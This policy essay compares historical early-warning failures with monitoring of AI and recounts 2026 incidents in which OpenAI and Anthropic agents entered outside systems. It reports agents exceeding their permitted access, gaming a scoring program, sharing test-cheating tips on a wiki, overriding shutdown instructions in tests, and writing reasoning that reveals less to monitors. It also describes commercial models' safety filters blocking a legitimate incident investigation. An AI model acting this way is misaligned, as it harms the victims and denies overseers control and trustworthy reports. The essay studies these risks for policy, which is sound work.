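The famine declaration was a poor signal for releasing money because it required people to be dying already. The UN's threshold for famine includes two deaths a day from hunger or related disease for every 10,000 people, or 100 deaths a day in a district of 500,000. ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia* therefore describes the response as "by definition, too late".

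Conflict, as well as a lack of money, obstructed aid to Somalia. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, mainly blame the war and the tactics of those involved in it, including foreign governments. They argue that agencies can respond to a famine warning in time only if they have staff in the country, access to the hungry, enough money, legal protection and the capacity to deliver aid. The World Food Programme had suspended work in much of the south in 2010 because of threats from the armed group al-Shabaab. Charities also feared prosecution under American counter-terrorism law if the group seized their aid.

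Donors acted sooner during the next severe drought. Concern Worldwide's *How a rapid response helped to avert famine in Somalia this year* dates the first official notice of a possible famine to 16 January 2017. Watkins (2017) reported in *How to Free Children Like Samira from Somalia’s Cycle of Drought, Conflict* that donors had delivered $667 million by early September and that no famine had occurred. The number of acutely malnourished children still rose by 50 per cent, to 1.4 million.

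Monitors had warned clearly both times, so the faster response must have had other causes. Aid agencies, donors and Somali officials remembered 2011 and coordinated their appeals, according to ODI's *The 2017 pre-famine response in Somalia*. Some of the money was also easier to move because Britain had built an emergency reserve, the Internal Risk Facility, into its existing aid programme. Concern Worldwide's local programme had already been helping half of its target communities for seven months when the January notice came.

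The success was real but hard to measure. A review for DFID, the British aid ministry, concluded that nobody could prove aid had averted a famine, because Somalis' own efforts might have been enough. ODI thought that even the 2017 response was late, because agencies should have adapted their programmes on a large scale in 2016.

### Money released on preset triggers

Aid agencies increasingly decide in advance when to spend their reserves. They choose a forecast level that will trigger the response, agree what each organisation will do when the forecast reaches it, and commit the money. In July 2020 the UN's emergency fund used this method in Bangladesh, releasing $5.2 million for flood relief on the basis of river forecasts. Families received cash before the water peaked.

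Early help can be worthwhile even with a fairly high rate of false alarms. If it costs $10 million per alarm and saves $30 million in emergency aid when the alarm is correct, it breaks even when one alarm in three is correct, without counting any lives saved.

A trigger works only for a harm that somebody has planned for. The organisations that set it may also choose a high threshold to protect their budgets, which would repeat the delay of 2011.

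### Conflict warnings and the gap before action

The warning-response gap is the failure of decision-makers to act on a warning. Rwanda in 1994 is one of the clearest examples. On 11 January General Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN peacekeepers there, cabled New York about an informant who trained militiamen. The man had orders to register all Tutsi in the capital, suspected this was for their extermination, and said his men could kill up to 1,000 in 20 minutes. He also described a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its troops.

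Dallaire wanted to seize the militia's weapons within 36 hours. UN headquarters refused because it considered a raid outside the mission's mandate, and told him to inform Rwanda's president and three Western ambassadors. The genocide began on 7 April, 86 days after the cable, and killed about 800,000 people. Ten Belgian peacekeepers died on the first day, Belgium withdrew its troops, and the Security Council cut the force to about 270.

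Dallaire himself said the information in the cable might be a trap. The UN had also recently lost peacekeepers in Somalia and feared another disaster. But in 1999 an independent inquiry led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister, criticised officials for not following up the cable or taking it to the Security Council. The inquiry blamed the wider failure on a lack of resources and political will. Rwanda's government held a seat on the Council in 1994, so it could take part in discussions about how to respond.

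*The Power and Limits of Data for Peace* (Bressan, 2024) describes a more regular system that the European Union has tried to build since 2012. A statistical model ranks countries by their risk of violence over the next one to four years, and officials add intelligence and expert judgement. Senior managers then choose ten priority countries from a list of 20, inform the member states, and have specialists study each country and recommend preventive action.

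Bressan praises the analysis but thinks the follow-up is the system's greatest weakness. EU offices in the priority countries have to report what they did, but they usually get no extra money and are not bound to follow the recommendations. The EU did not increase prevention spending in Georgia before the 2008 war, in Mali before 2012 or in Burkina Faso before 2015, despite outside warnings in at least the Georgian case.

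The cases of Georgia and Mali are better evidence of the EU's habits than of its warning system, which began only in 2012. Outsiders cannot test the system very well because the EU keeps its list of priorities secret. They can compare EU spending with public warnings, but not with the warnings the EU's own officials received.

Experts disagree about who is mainly responsible for the gap between warning and response. Monnier, Benett and colleagues, in *Warning Without Response*, blame bad incentives and a low tolerance for risk more than weak evidence. Governments dealing with a current crisis ask for more certainty about the next one. Mandates are unclear, nobody has agreed what should trigger action, and in some places no team is ready to respond. Bressan puts more of the burden on those who warn, arguing that leaders can't be expected to act on vague messages from unclear sources.

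There is support for both explanations of why older warnings failed, that they were too vague and that the people who received them were unwilling to act. The IMF's risk lists before 2008 were too vague to guide a finance minister, so better drafting might have helped. The warnings about Somalia and Rwanda named the place and the kind of harm, and more detail would probably have made little difference to a donor or official who was unwilling to act.

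### Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

International inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked its declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. That material was in order, but Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha and partly at sites it had never declared.

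Routine inspectors could visit only agreed points where Iraq kept declared material, so they could verify Iraq's list but not find out what it omitted. The IAEA could in principle request a special inspection elsewhere, but had never used that power to look for an undeclared site.

After the war, the Security Council gave inspectors access to any site in Iraq. With help from foreign intelligence, they uncovered the main parts of the programme within months. In June 1991 they photographed lorries carrying away enrichment equipment that Iraq had tried to hide.

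The IAEA's board then widened the agency's powers in other countries by approving the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that join declare far more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and take dust samples that may reveal undeclared work. More than 140 states have joined voluntarily.

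Better detection did not guarantee a response. In 1992 the IAEA's samples showed that North Korea had given a false account of its plutonium. The agency asked for a special inspection in February 1993, but North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, 13 years after governments learned of the false account.

The IAEA also had to contradict the United States, its most powerful member, over Iraq. In March 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month and found no such programme. The agency showed the independence that IMF staff lacked before 2008, but it could not make governments accept its conclusion.

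### Conditions for a successful warning

The table shows the first step of the warning chain that clearly failed in each case.

| Case | Evidence the monitor could see | Who received a warning | Action and money agreed beforehand | First clear failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF before 2008 | Enough to recognise serious risks | Member governments, in vague terms | None | Assessment |
| WHO in 2020 | Public reports, then what China supplied | All governments | Few binding commitments | Decision |
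| Somalia, 2011 | Good data on rain, prices and hunger | Donors and aid agencies | Little | Decision |
| Somalia, 2017 | Similar data | Donors, aid agencies and the Somali government | Some reserves and flexible programmes | None, though action was late |
| Rwanda, 1994 | An informant and the peacekeepers' own observations | UN headquarters and three embassies | None | Decision |
| Iraq before 1991 | Declared nuclear material | Nobody | None for undeclared sites | Detection |

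Access made the largest difference in Iraq, where the same agency found the programme soon after its inspectors could go anywhere. It mattered less in the IMF case, where staff had the data but misread it. A monitor also needs people who can disagree with colleagues and powerful members without damaging their careers.

The recipient of a warning has to be able to act on it. UN headquarters received the Rwanda cable but thought it had neither the mandate nor the troops for a raid. WHO's warning reached every government, but many had no plan for who should do what.

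Triggers and funding agreed in advance address the decision stage, where three of these six cases failed. The evidence for them is encouraging but limited. Somalia in 2017 differed from Somalia in 2011 in several ways, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the reserve funding.

### How much applies to AI

Access matters at least as much for AI. A testing institute that sees only the models a developer submits is in the same position as the IAEA in Iraq before 1991, because the developer may have a more capable model for internal use only. Undeclared work is also harder to find. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that a laboratory can identify, but copying a trained AI model's files leaves no comparable trace.

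AI monitors could easily repeat the IMF's deference to large members. The IMF's economists hesitated to challenge central banks that had better data and many more specialists. AI monitors depend on developers with the same advantages, and most leading developers are in one powerful country. An international body could set up a small team that bypasses normal review, as the IMF did, but it would also need to publish enough of its warnings for outsiders to judge them.

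Deciding who should receive a warning is harder for AI because private companies control the systems. A famine warning goes to donors and agencies that have handled many food crises. A warning about an AI agent might have to reach its developer, a cloud provider, several governments and the hospitals it could attack. The developer can often act fastest because it can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, which is impossible with a virus or a drought. But a shutdown requires the developer's consent or a regulator with the power to order it, and it does not stop copies that people have already downloaded.

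Preset triggers are useful for AI but much harder to calibrate than drought triggers. A relief agency can test a rainfall trigger against decades of records and count how often it would have raised a false alarm. There have been too few AI crises to do the same. Developers, unlike droughts, can also respond to the trigger, for example by choosing tests on which a model scores just below the threshold.

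Governments could therefore match each step to the strength of the evidence, as Ansoff advised companies to do. If a test of an AI model's hacking ability gave a worrying result, they might fund hospitals to rehearse software repairs, which would speed up the repairs. If a second laboratory confirmed the result, a regulator might be allowed to restrict access to the model. The restriction would require legal authority, which a relief fund does not need.

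Labour shocks are the most promising area for a tested trigger. The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically when a state's unemployment passes a set level. A similar rule could release money for retraining when hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI falls well behind hiring in other jobs. Economists could check the rule against past recessions to see how often an ordinary downturn would have triggered it.

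## What monitors foresaw and missed in the AI incidents of 2026

AI monitors still have few events to check their warnings against. In several incidents in 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic entered computer systems that the companies had not meant them to access. Experts had already warned about such agents, so these incidents are a first test of what monitoring bodies foresaw and how quickly they learned what had happened.

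### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a large online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face's AI-assisted security software detected the intrusion that week, and the company announced it on 16 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not which model they used or who was behind them.

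OpenAI did not recognise its own agents either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). An internal alert on 19 July led it to evidence the next day that the agents were its own, and it said so publicly on 21 July. Recognising them sooner might have prevented a further breach on 19 July, when OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to part of its own cloud systems.

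OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Executives had also ignored security concerns that two employees raised with them months before the attack, according to a New York Times article listed in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026).

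OpenAI had about six weeks' warning from the first sign, or 14 days from the June alert. That was ample time to act, since a developer can stop an evaluation within hours. Monitoring bodies had no warning because OpenAI did not disclose the signs until August.

### Cases that took months to surface

Another group of OpenAI agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming site, to exchange tips on cheating in tests. The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the public found out in early September from Reuters and from independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective, and that OpenAI confirmed the story only afterwards. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

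The agents had made more than 15,000 edits on public pages, and about half of their accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Anyone could have read the edits without a developer's permission. The wiki is therefore the clearest case of something international monitors missed. They usually lack access to the evidence, but in this case they did not know where to look.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, even though the portal had refused some of its requests. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but did not email the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the event. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute learned of it nine days after that email.

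The government made the case public on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the agent (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

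Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April. Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents entered outside systems, but Jose and Thomas give no dates that would show how long disclosure took. A monitor's own tests can also go wrong. The AI Incident Database links to a Transformer article that discusses tests by Britain's AI Security Institute among new examples of unintended hacking on the open internet.

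In the table, "international assessment" means a published judgement by experts working for an international body. Days are counted from the start of the event unless otherwise noted.

| Event | First detection, and by whom | First public notice | First international assessment | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic, in a later search of its records | 30 July | None known | 91 to 120 to public notice, depending on the day in April |
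| OpenAI agents use the German wiki for about two months | The site's moderators, by June | Early September | None known | About 70 to 100 from the moderators' first deletions to public notice |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 24 September | None known | 84 to the government, 98 to public notice |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, within days | 16 July | UN panel, 21 September | 5 to public notice, 72 to the assessment |

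Intrusions became public fastest when the victim noticed them and was willing to talk. Hugging Face is an AI company with modern security software, whereas the Medicare portal was an old system that the government now plans to replace. Most hospitals and local authorities probably have systems more like the portal, so they would depend on the developer to tell them about an intrusion.

A legal deadline would have removed only part of the Medicare delay. The EU's code of practice sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If Australia had had the same limit and it had covered this case, the government would have heard by 17 August, assuming OpenAI first noticed the incident on 12 August. That is 24 days sooner than it did hear, but still 60 days after the event.

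### How the monitors performed

The OECD's automated monitor listed incidents quickly once they became news. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (OECD, 2026) recorded the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, four days after the announcement. It left open whether the cause was malfunction or misuse, which was reasonable because OpenAI had not yet come forward.

After OpenAI did so, the monitor added a separate entry for the same break-in, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). A third entry, from August, combined the break-in with incidents at Meta and Anthropic. Although the monitor is supposed to recognise repeated events, counting its entries as separate incidents would inflate the total. Its figures can also differ from other accounts. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) gives more than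 18,000 messages, while Nolan reports more than 15,000 edits. The OECD does not treat the monitor's machine-written summaries as its official view.

National agencies also gave advice without knowing about incidents in their own countries. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, recommended live monitoring of AI agents and a way to halt them. An agent had entered the Medicare portal 36 days earlier, but the directorate's cybersecurity centre did not hear about it until 53 days after the advice was published. The advice was sound, but it was for organisations that run their own agents, so it would not have helped the portal's operators notice someone else's.

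When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and examined more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. A monitoring body that wants to assess such incidents quickly would need to have a similar model set up beforehand.

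### Scoring the warnings

On 20 February 2026, about two months before the earliest of these break-ins, Bengio spoke at a discussion of the new edition of the International AI Safety Report. The emerging risk he singled out was the rapid rise of agents that can work for long periods, access credentials and the internet, and interact with each other, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

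Bengio's description closely fits the Hugging Face case, in which the agents worked for days, used credentials and exchanged about 70,000 messages. The February report was more cautious about loss of control. It judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to escape human control in the most serious sense, though they were improving in relevant areas. The 2026 incidents have not contradicted that judgment, since OpenAI eventually stopped its agents.

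The UN panel said in its 1 July report that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to Rudaw. It added that evidence of such cases was accumulating, and that AI systems in laboratory tests had overridden safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Le Poidevin reported that the panel also warned of losing control over increasingly autonomous and deceptive systems. The panel had also documented the steep rise in scores on hacking tests.

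By the time the panel published its report, agents had already entered the Medicare portal, the German wiki and the three organisations in Anthropic's case, though the panel could not have known this. The report could therefore serve as a warning only for Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked ten days later. A developer can check within ten days whether its test agents can reach the internet, but governments cannot agree on a rule requiring that check in so little time.

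| Warning | What it specified | What it left out | Kind of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report and Bengio's remarks, February | Agents with long working times, credentials, internet access and contact with each other | Developer, target and date | Strategic, before all four cases |
| UN panel's report, 1 July | Agents that break instructions, growing hacking ability, possible loss of control | Developer, target and date | Strategic for Hugging Face, too late for the other three |
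| OpenAI's internal alert, 27 June | The agents and evaluation involved | The eventual victim | Tactical, but only OpenAI received it |

Both expert reports gave good strategic warning, because the harm they described occurred. Neither gave tactical warning, which was hardly possible without access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's test records.

The June alert qualifies as tactical even though it did not mention Hugging Face, because OpenAI could have prevented the attack by stopping the evaluation. The company later admitted that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". But the on-call staff's decision is much easier to defend if they received hundreds of alerts a week, nearly all harmless, than if they received two. Independent investigators should ask how many other alerts there were, which would help them judge the decision.

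The strategic warnings also had a gap, because much of the discussion before July concerned criminals who use AI. The attackers who broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own tests, although Hugging Face first thought the break-in matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. A regulator who had prepared only for criminals would have asked hospitals to improve their defences, which was worthwhile, but might not have asked OpenAI what its test agents could reach.

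### The UN panel's first thematic brief

The UN panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, 67 days after Hugging Face's announcement. It spent much of that time waiting for evidence. OpenAI released its technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research released an independent analysis. The brief followed 26 days later, which is fast for part-time experts.

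*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, mainly finds that three conditions for loss of control were present together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The paper also says that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of agents as they become more capable.

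The panel distinguishes a misaligned goal from ordinary incompetence. It argues that improving an AI agent's planning helps if the agent has misunderstood a task, but may make things worse if the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel as saying that the incident "exposed failures in several layers at once", including monitoring and response.

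The panel makes no recommendations but reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, including the incident reporting that scientists called for again in October. Its brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, so it is a strategic warning, and reviewers will find it as hard to score as the July report.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* notes that no organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. When the brief came out, for example, OpenAI had known about the Medicare case for at least 40 days and the Australian government for 11, but the public did not hear of it for another three days.

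OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the signs missed in May and June. The company gave the investigators a few days at its offices. METR thanked OpenAI for about 1,300 records of agents' activity and called this an excellent precedent. But David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Fortune that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access, and called for dozens of properly independent investigators with as much time as they need.

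### Engineering failures or misaligned goals?

Yann LeCun and others regard the incidents mainly as engineering failures, and the Hugging Face case gives this view considerable support. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, and staff let the evaluation continue after an alert. The UN panel accepts part of this explanation, since its "default interpretation" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* adds that AI models have cheated on tests for years and have recently become excellent hackers, so it was not especially surprising that they combined the two. But the post argues that people who play down the idea of a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point.

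Poor isolation let the agents reach Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why they tried. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers to the test and were mainly trying to fool the scoring program into accepting them, a goal nobody had given them. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The Medicare case is even harder to blame on a badly built hacking test, because that agent was looking up health spending.

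LeCun's side can reply that training is also engineering. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. An agent that has learned to take shortcuts will also take them on a government website. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers know how to correct such training, and whether the correction will still work on more capable models.

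Future incidents could help decide between these views. If LeCun is right, better isolation and training should make break-ins rarer and keep them rare. If the panel's graver concern is justified, stronger agents will find new ways around the safeguards and hide their actions better. One early finding, about a single model, supports the panel's concern. After the attack, OpenAI began checking more closely the reasoning its models write out as they work, but its tests of Astra, released in September, found that this reasoning reveals much less about possible misbehaviour than before.

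A monitor could have acted on the engineering explanation in June. An inspector with access to OpenAI's alerts could have asked whether the agents were properly isolated and demanded a halt until they were. An outsider can check both the isolation and the halt. Nobody has a comparable test for whether training has given an agent a goal of its own, so an inspector who suspected a misaligned goal would have had little to measure.

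In June, an inspector could have acted on the engineering explanation without rejecting the panel's, because isolation and prompt alerts make sense under both. But once a developer has fixed its systems and passed inspection, LeCun's view would allow it to go on to a stronger model, while the panel's concern would be a reason to ask for more evidence first.

### How much four cases can prove

International monitors gave no tactical warning in any of the four cases in the table. Chance could explain this, since monitors with an even chance of warning about each case would miss all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴) if the cases were independent. But three of the cases involve OpenAI's agents in overlapping months, perhaps with the same faults in training, so the four together are weaker evidence than four independent cases would be.

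The strategic warnings may also seem more accurate than they were, because it is easy to pick out the passages on agents after agents have caused trouble. A fair assessment would cover every risk that the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel described, including those that have not materialised.

None of the incidents caused a society-wide crisis. They can show how news of a security failure travels, but they provide almost no evidence of whether monitors would foresee a wave of job losses or a run on the banks. In a fast-moving crisis, governments might share information sooner than they did for a minor breach, or officials might be too busy to share it at all.

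Most of the known cases come from companies that searched their own records and published what they found. OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident in August during a review that it began partly because of Hugging Face, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. A developer that has never done such a review would have nothing to report, so it would look safer in public incident counts than the companies that looked and published.

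## Whether monitoring can replace a pause

A pause is a halt to some defined AI development or deployment until a condition is met, while a slowdown only reduces the pace. A government that wants neither can let developers carry on, pay for good monitors, and stop development only if they warn of serious harm. The case for this policy has four premises:

1. Serious harm gives signs beforehand.
2. Monitors will detect those signs.
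3. The lead time will exceed the response time.
4. The people who receive the warning will act.

If all four are true, a pause before any warning gives up the benefits of AI for nothing. If one is false, the harm arrives while development is still at full speed. How plausible they are depends on the kind of harm. A labour shock shows up in payroll records for years, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face took three days.

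### Do small incidents come before large ones?

AI safety researchers call an early, survivable failure a warning shot. Those who expect warning shots argue that AI abilities grow in steps and that many people use each model, so a system that tends to deceive or break into computers will probably do so clumsily before it can do so well.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats the Hugging Face break-in as a warning of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His argument assumes that the small failure and the large one have the same cause and differ only in the agents' abilities.

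Factory safety experts have long argued about a similar assumption, that reducing small accidents prevents disasters. Many managers drew this conclusion from the work of Herbert Heinrich, an employee of an American insurer, who claimed in 1931 that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. But in 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and a review panel found that the company had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that its processes were safe. Falls and cuts have different causes from explosions. In the same way, we learn little about the risk of an agent escaping by counting chatbots' factual errors, and more by counting escapes from tests.

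The main objection to expecting a warning shot is that a dangerous AI system might avoid giving one. If it had goals that conflicted with people's and could tell that a failed attempt to pursue them would get it shut down, it would have a reason to wait until it was likely to succeed. Monitors would then see incidents only from systems that were too weak to cause a disaster or did not take care to hide. The agents at Hugging Face did not wait, and they left investigators a long record of their messages. This is reassuring about those agents, but more capable ones might still hide.

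A more modest version of the objection, from security engineering, is that warning shots are likely but a safety plan should still work without them. This is hard to reject, because even a one-in-five chance of no usable warning makes waiting much riskier.

People can also disagree about whether the same incident was a warning. Amodei wants every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, while LeCun regards such incidents as engineering failures. If escapes keep ending without serious harm, officials may learn to ignore them.

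### Could monitors miss the signs?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), testing before release has become less reliable because more models recognise tests or exploit loopholes in them.

Adding testers helps only if they use different methods. Testers who all run the same test can miss the same problems, just as banks that share a model can fail together.

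However, monitors have other methods. The United Nations panel describes testing models in changing, realistic environments, tracking them after release, and studying what happens inside them, which is called interpretability. In one interpretability method, researchers train a second program on a model's internal activity to judge whether the model is being honest. This might expose a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test. But outsiders can use the method on a closed model only if its developer gives them much deeper access than most now have.

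### Is there enough time?

AI may be shortening the lead time. Amodei writes that AI progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. Parliaments and hospitals have not sped up to match.

A pause also takes time to arrange. PauseAI, a campaign group, accepts in its reply to critics, *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, that persuading governments and bringing a treaty into force could take many years. If monitors give 12 months' warning and governments need 24 months to agree on a pause, the pause comes a year late. Better monitoring might lengthen the warning by a few months, but governments would still have to start negotiating long before it came.

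Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, expect much longer lead times because, they argue, AI changes society only as fast as organisations can adopt it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their joint work, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold over decades. dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that the two reject a "fast takeoff", in which superintelligent models arrive within the next few years, but do not necessarily reject the possibility of such models.

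Their argument is convincing for jobs, because an insurer has to reorganise its work before it can replace its clerks. It is weaker for hacking, because an attacker can use AI whether or not the victim has adopted it.

### Will those who are warned act?

Officials and donors failed to act on clear warnings about Rwanda and Somalia. AI companies also have a commercial reason to ask for more proof. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for "evidence-based policy" helped delay regulation and protect the industries. They propose 15 goals for regulators that would produce more evidence, but they object to a standard of proof so high that governments neglect some risks altogether.

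Defenders of waiting reply that companies and governments can commit themselves in advance. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out schemes, from voluntary to legally binding, in which developers stop when a model fails certain tests. Companies have also acted on inconclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But they still released the models, and a halt would have cost them far more than adding safeguards did.

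Governments' unwillingness to act is a problem for an immediate pause as well as for monitoring, because a government that would ignore a warning of a specific danger is even less likely to stop development without one. Doubt that governments will act is a good reason to seek binding commitments, but it does little to support pausing now rather than relying on monitoring.

### The evidence dilemma

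Governments face what the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the evidence dilemma. Early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. If AI abilities leap suddenly, waiting could even make the harm impossible to reduce.

The 2026 edition adds that early action can entrench measures that don't work. For example, a rule written for chatbots may create jobs for inspectors and consultants, and still be in force when most of the danger comes from AI agents.

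The UN panel's version focuses on the danger of waiting too long. The panel cannot recommend a policy, but António Guterres could, and he told governments "do not wait" at the launch of its report, according to UN News (2026).

The 2025 edition suggested that early warning systems might reduce the dilemma, and described two kinds. The first triggers particular safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and the second requires developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. If a test cannot settle whether a model would help someone make a dangerous virus, the developer would be allowed to release it under the first kind of system but not under the second.

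"Waiting for the evidence" can therefore mean either carrying on or holding back. The UN panel describes better ways to measure AI, then calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Better measurement would shorten the wait, but governments would still have to decide what developers may do in the meantime.

### The choice in numbers

An invented example shows how the premises combine. There is a 5 per cent chance of a severe harm that would cause a loss of 100 units. A pause causes a loss of 3 units, whether it starts now or after a warning, and prevents the harm completely. If no harm is coming, monitors have a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm that causes a needless pause.

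Each of the four premises has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held. The chance of an effective warning is then 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. In general,

expected cost of waiting = p(1 − w)H + pwC + (1 − p)fC,

where p is the chance of harm, w the chance of an effective warning, H the cost of the harm, C the cost of a pause and f the chance of a false alarm.

| Part of the expected cost | Pause now | Wait for a warning |
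|---|---|---|
| Pause that starts immediately | 3 | 0 |
| Harm without an effective warning | 0 | 0.05 × 0.59 × 100 = 2.95 |
| Pause after a correct warning | 0 | 0.05 × 0.41 × 3 = 0.06 |
| Pause after a false alarm | 0 | 0.95 × 0.10 × 3 = 0.29 |
| Total | 3 | 3.3 |

Pausing now has a slightly lower expected loss than waiting and monitoring, even though the harm will probably never happen and each premise will probably hold. With neither a pause nor monitoring, the expected loss would be 5 units, and monitoring reduces it by 1.7.

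The result is easy to reverse. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Pause now | Wait for a warning | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3.3 | Pause |
| Chance of harm is 2.5% | 3 | 1.8 | Wait |
| Each premise has a 90% chance of holding | 3 | 2.1 | Wait |
| Each premise has a 60% chance of holding | 3 | 4.7 | Pause |
| False alarms are twice as likely | 3 | 3.6 | Pause |
| A pause costs 6 | 6 | 3.6 | Wait |
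| A pause removes only half the harm | 5.5 | 4.3 | Wait |

The two policies cost the same when the chance of harm is about 4.5 per cent. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to say whether it is 3 or 6 per cent, so the calculation can't settle the argument. The result depends mainly on the chance of severe harm, the reliability of warnings, the cost of a pause and how much harm a pause would prevent, all of which people seriously dispute. The false-alarm rate matters much less here, although frequent false alarms could also make officials less willing to act.

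Some people who fear human extinction support a pause without claiming to know the odds, because the harm would be so large. If the harm were 10,000 units instead of 100, pausing now would have the lower expected loss whenever the chance of harm exceeded about 0.05 per cent.

The example also leaves out what people might learn during a pause. A government that waits a year may discover that the danger is smaller than it feared, or researchers may use the time to find a safe method. The losses from a real pause would also depend on how long it lasts.

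### The case for halting first

PauseAI wants an international halt now because it believes the chance of a catastrophe soon is already large enough to justify one. It borrows a rule from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that someone facing an uncertain deadline should act as if it will fall on the earliest possible date. The halt would have no set end date, and development would resume only when there was broad technical and democratic agreement that people knew how to do it safely.

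PauseAI's proposed halt would cover general models above a certain size, those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and those expected to be more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4. The EU uses the same operations threshold to impose extra duties on developers rather than to stop them. Since GPT-4 dates from March 2023, the halt would apply to practically every new leading model.

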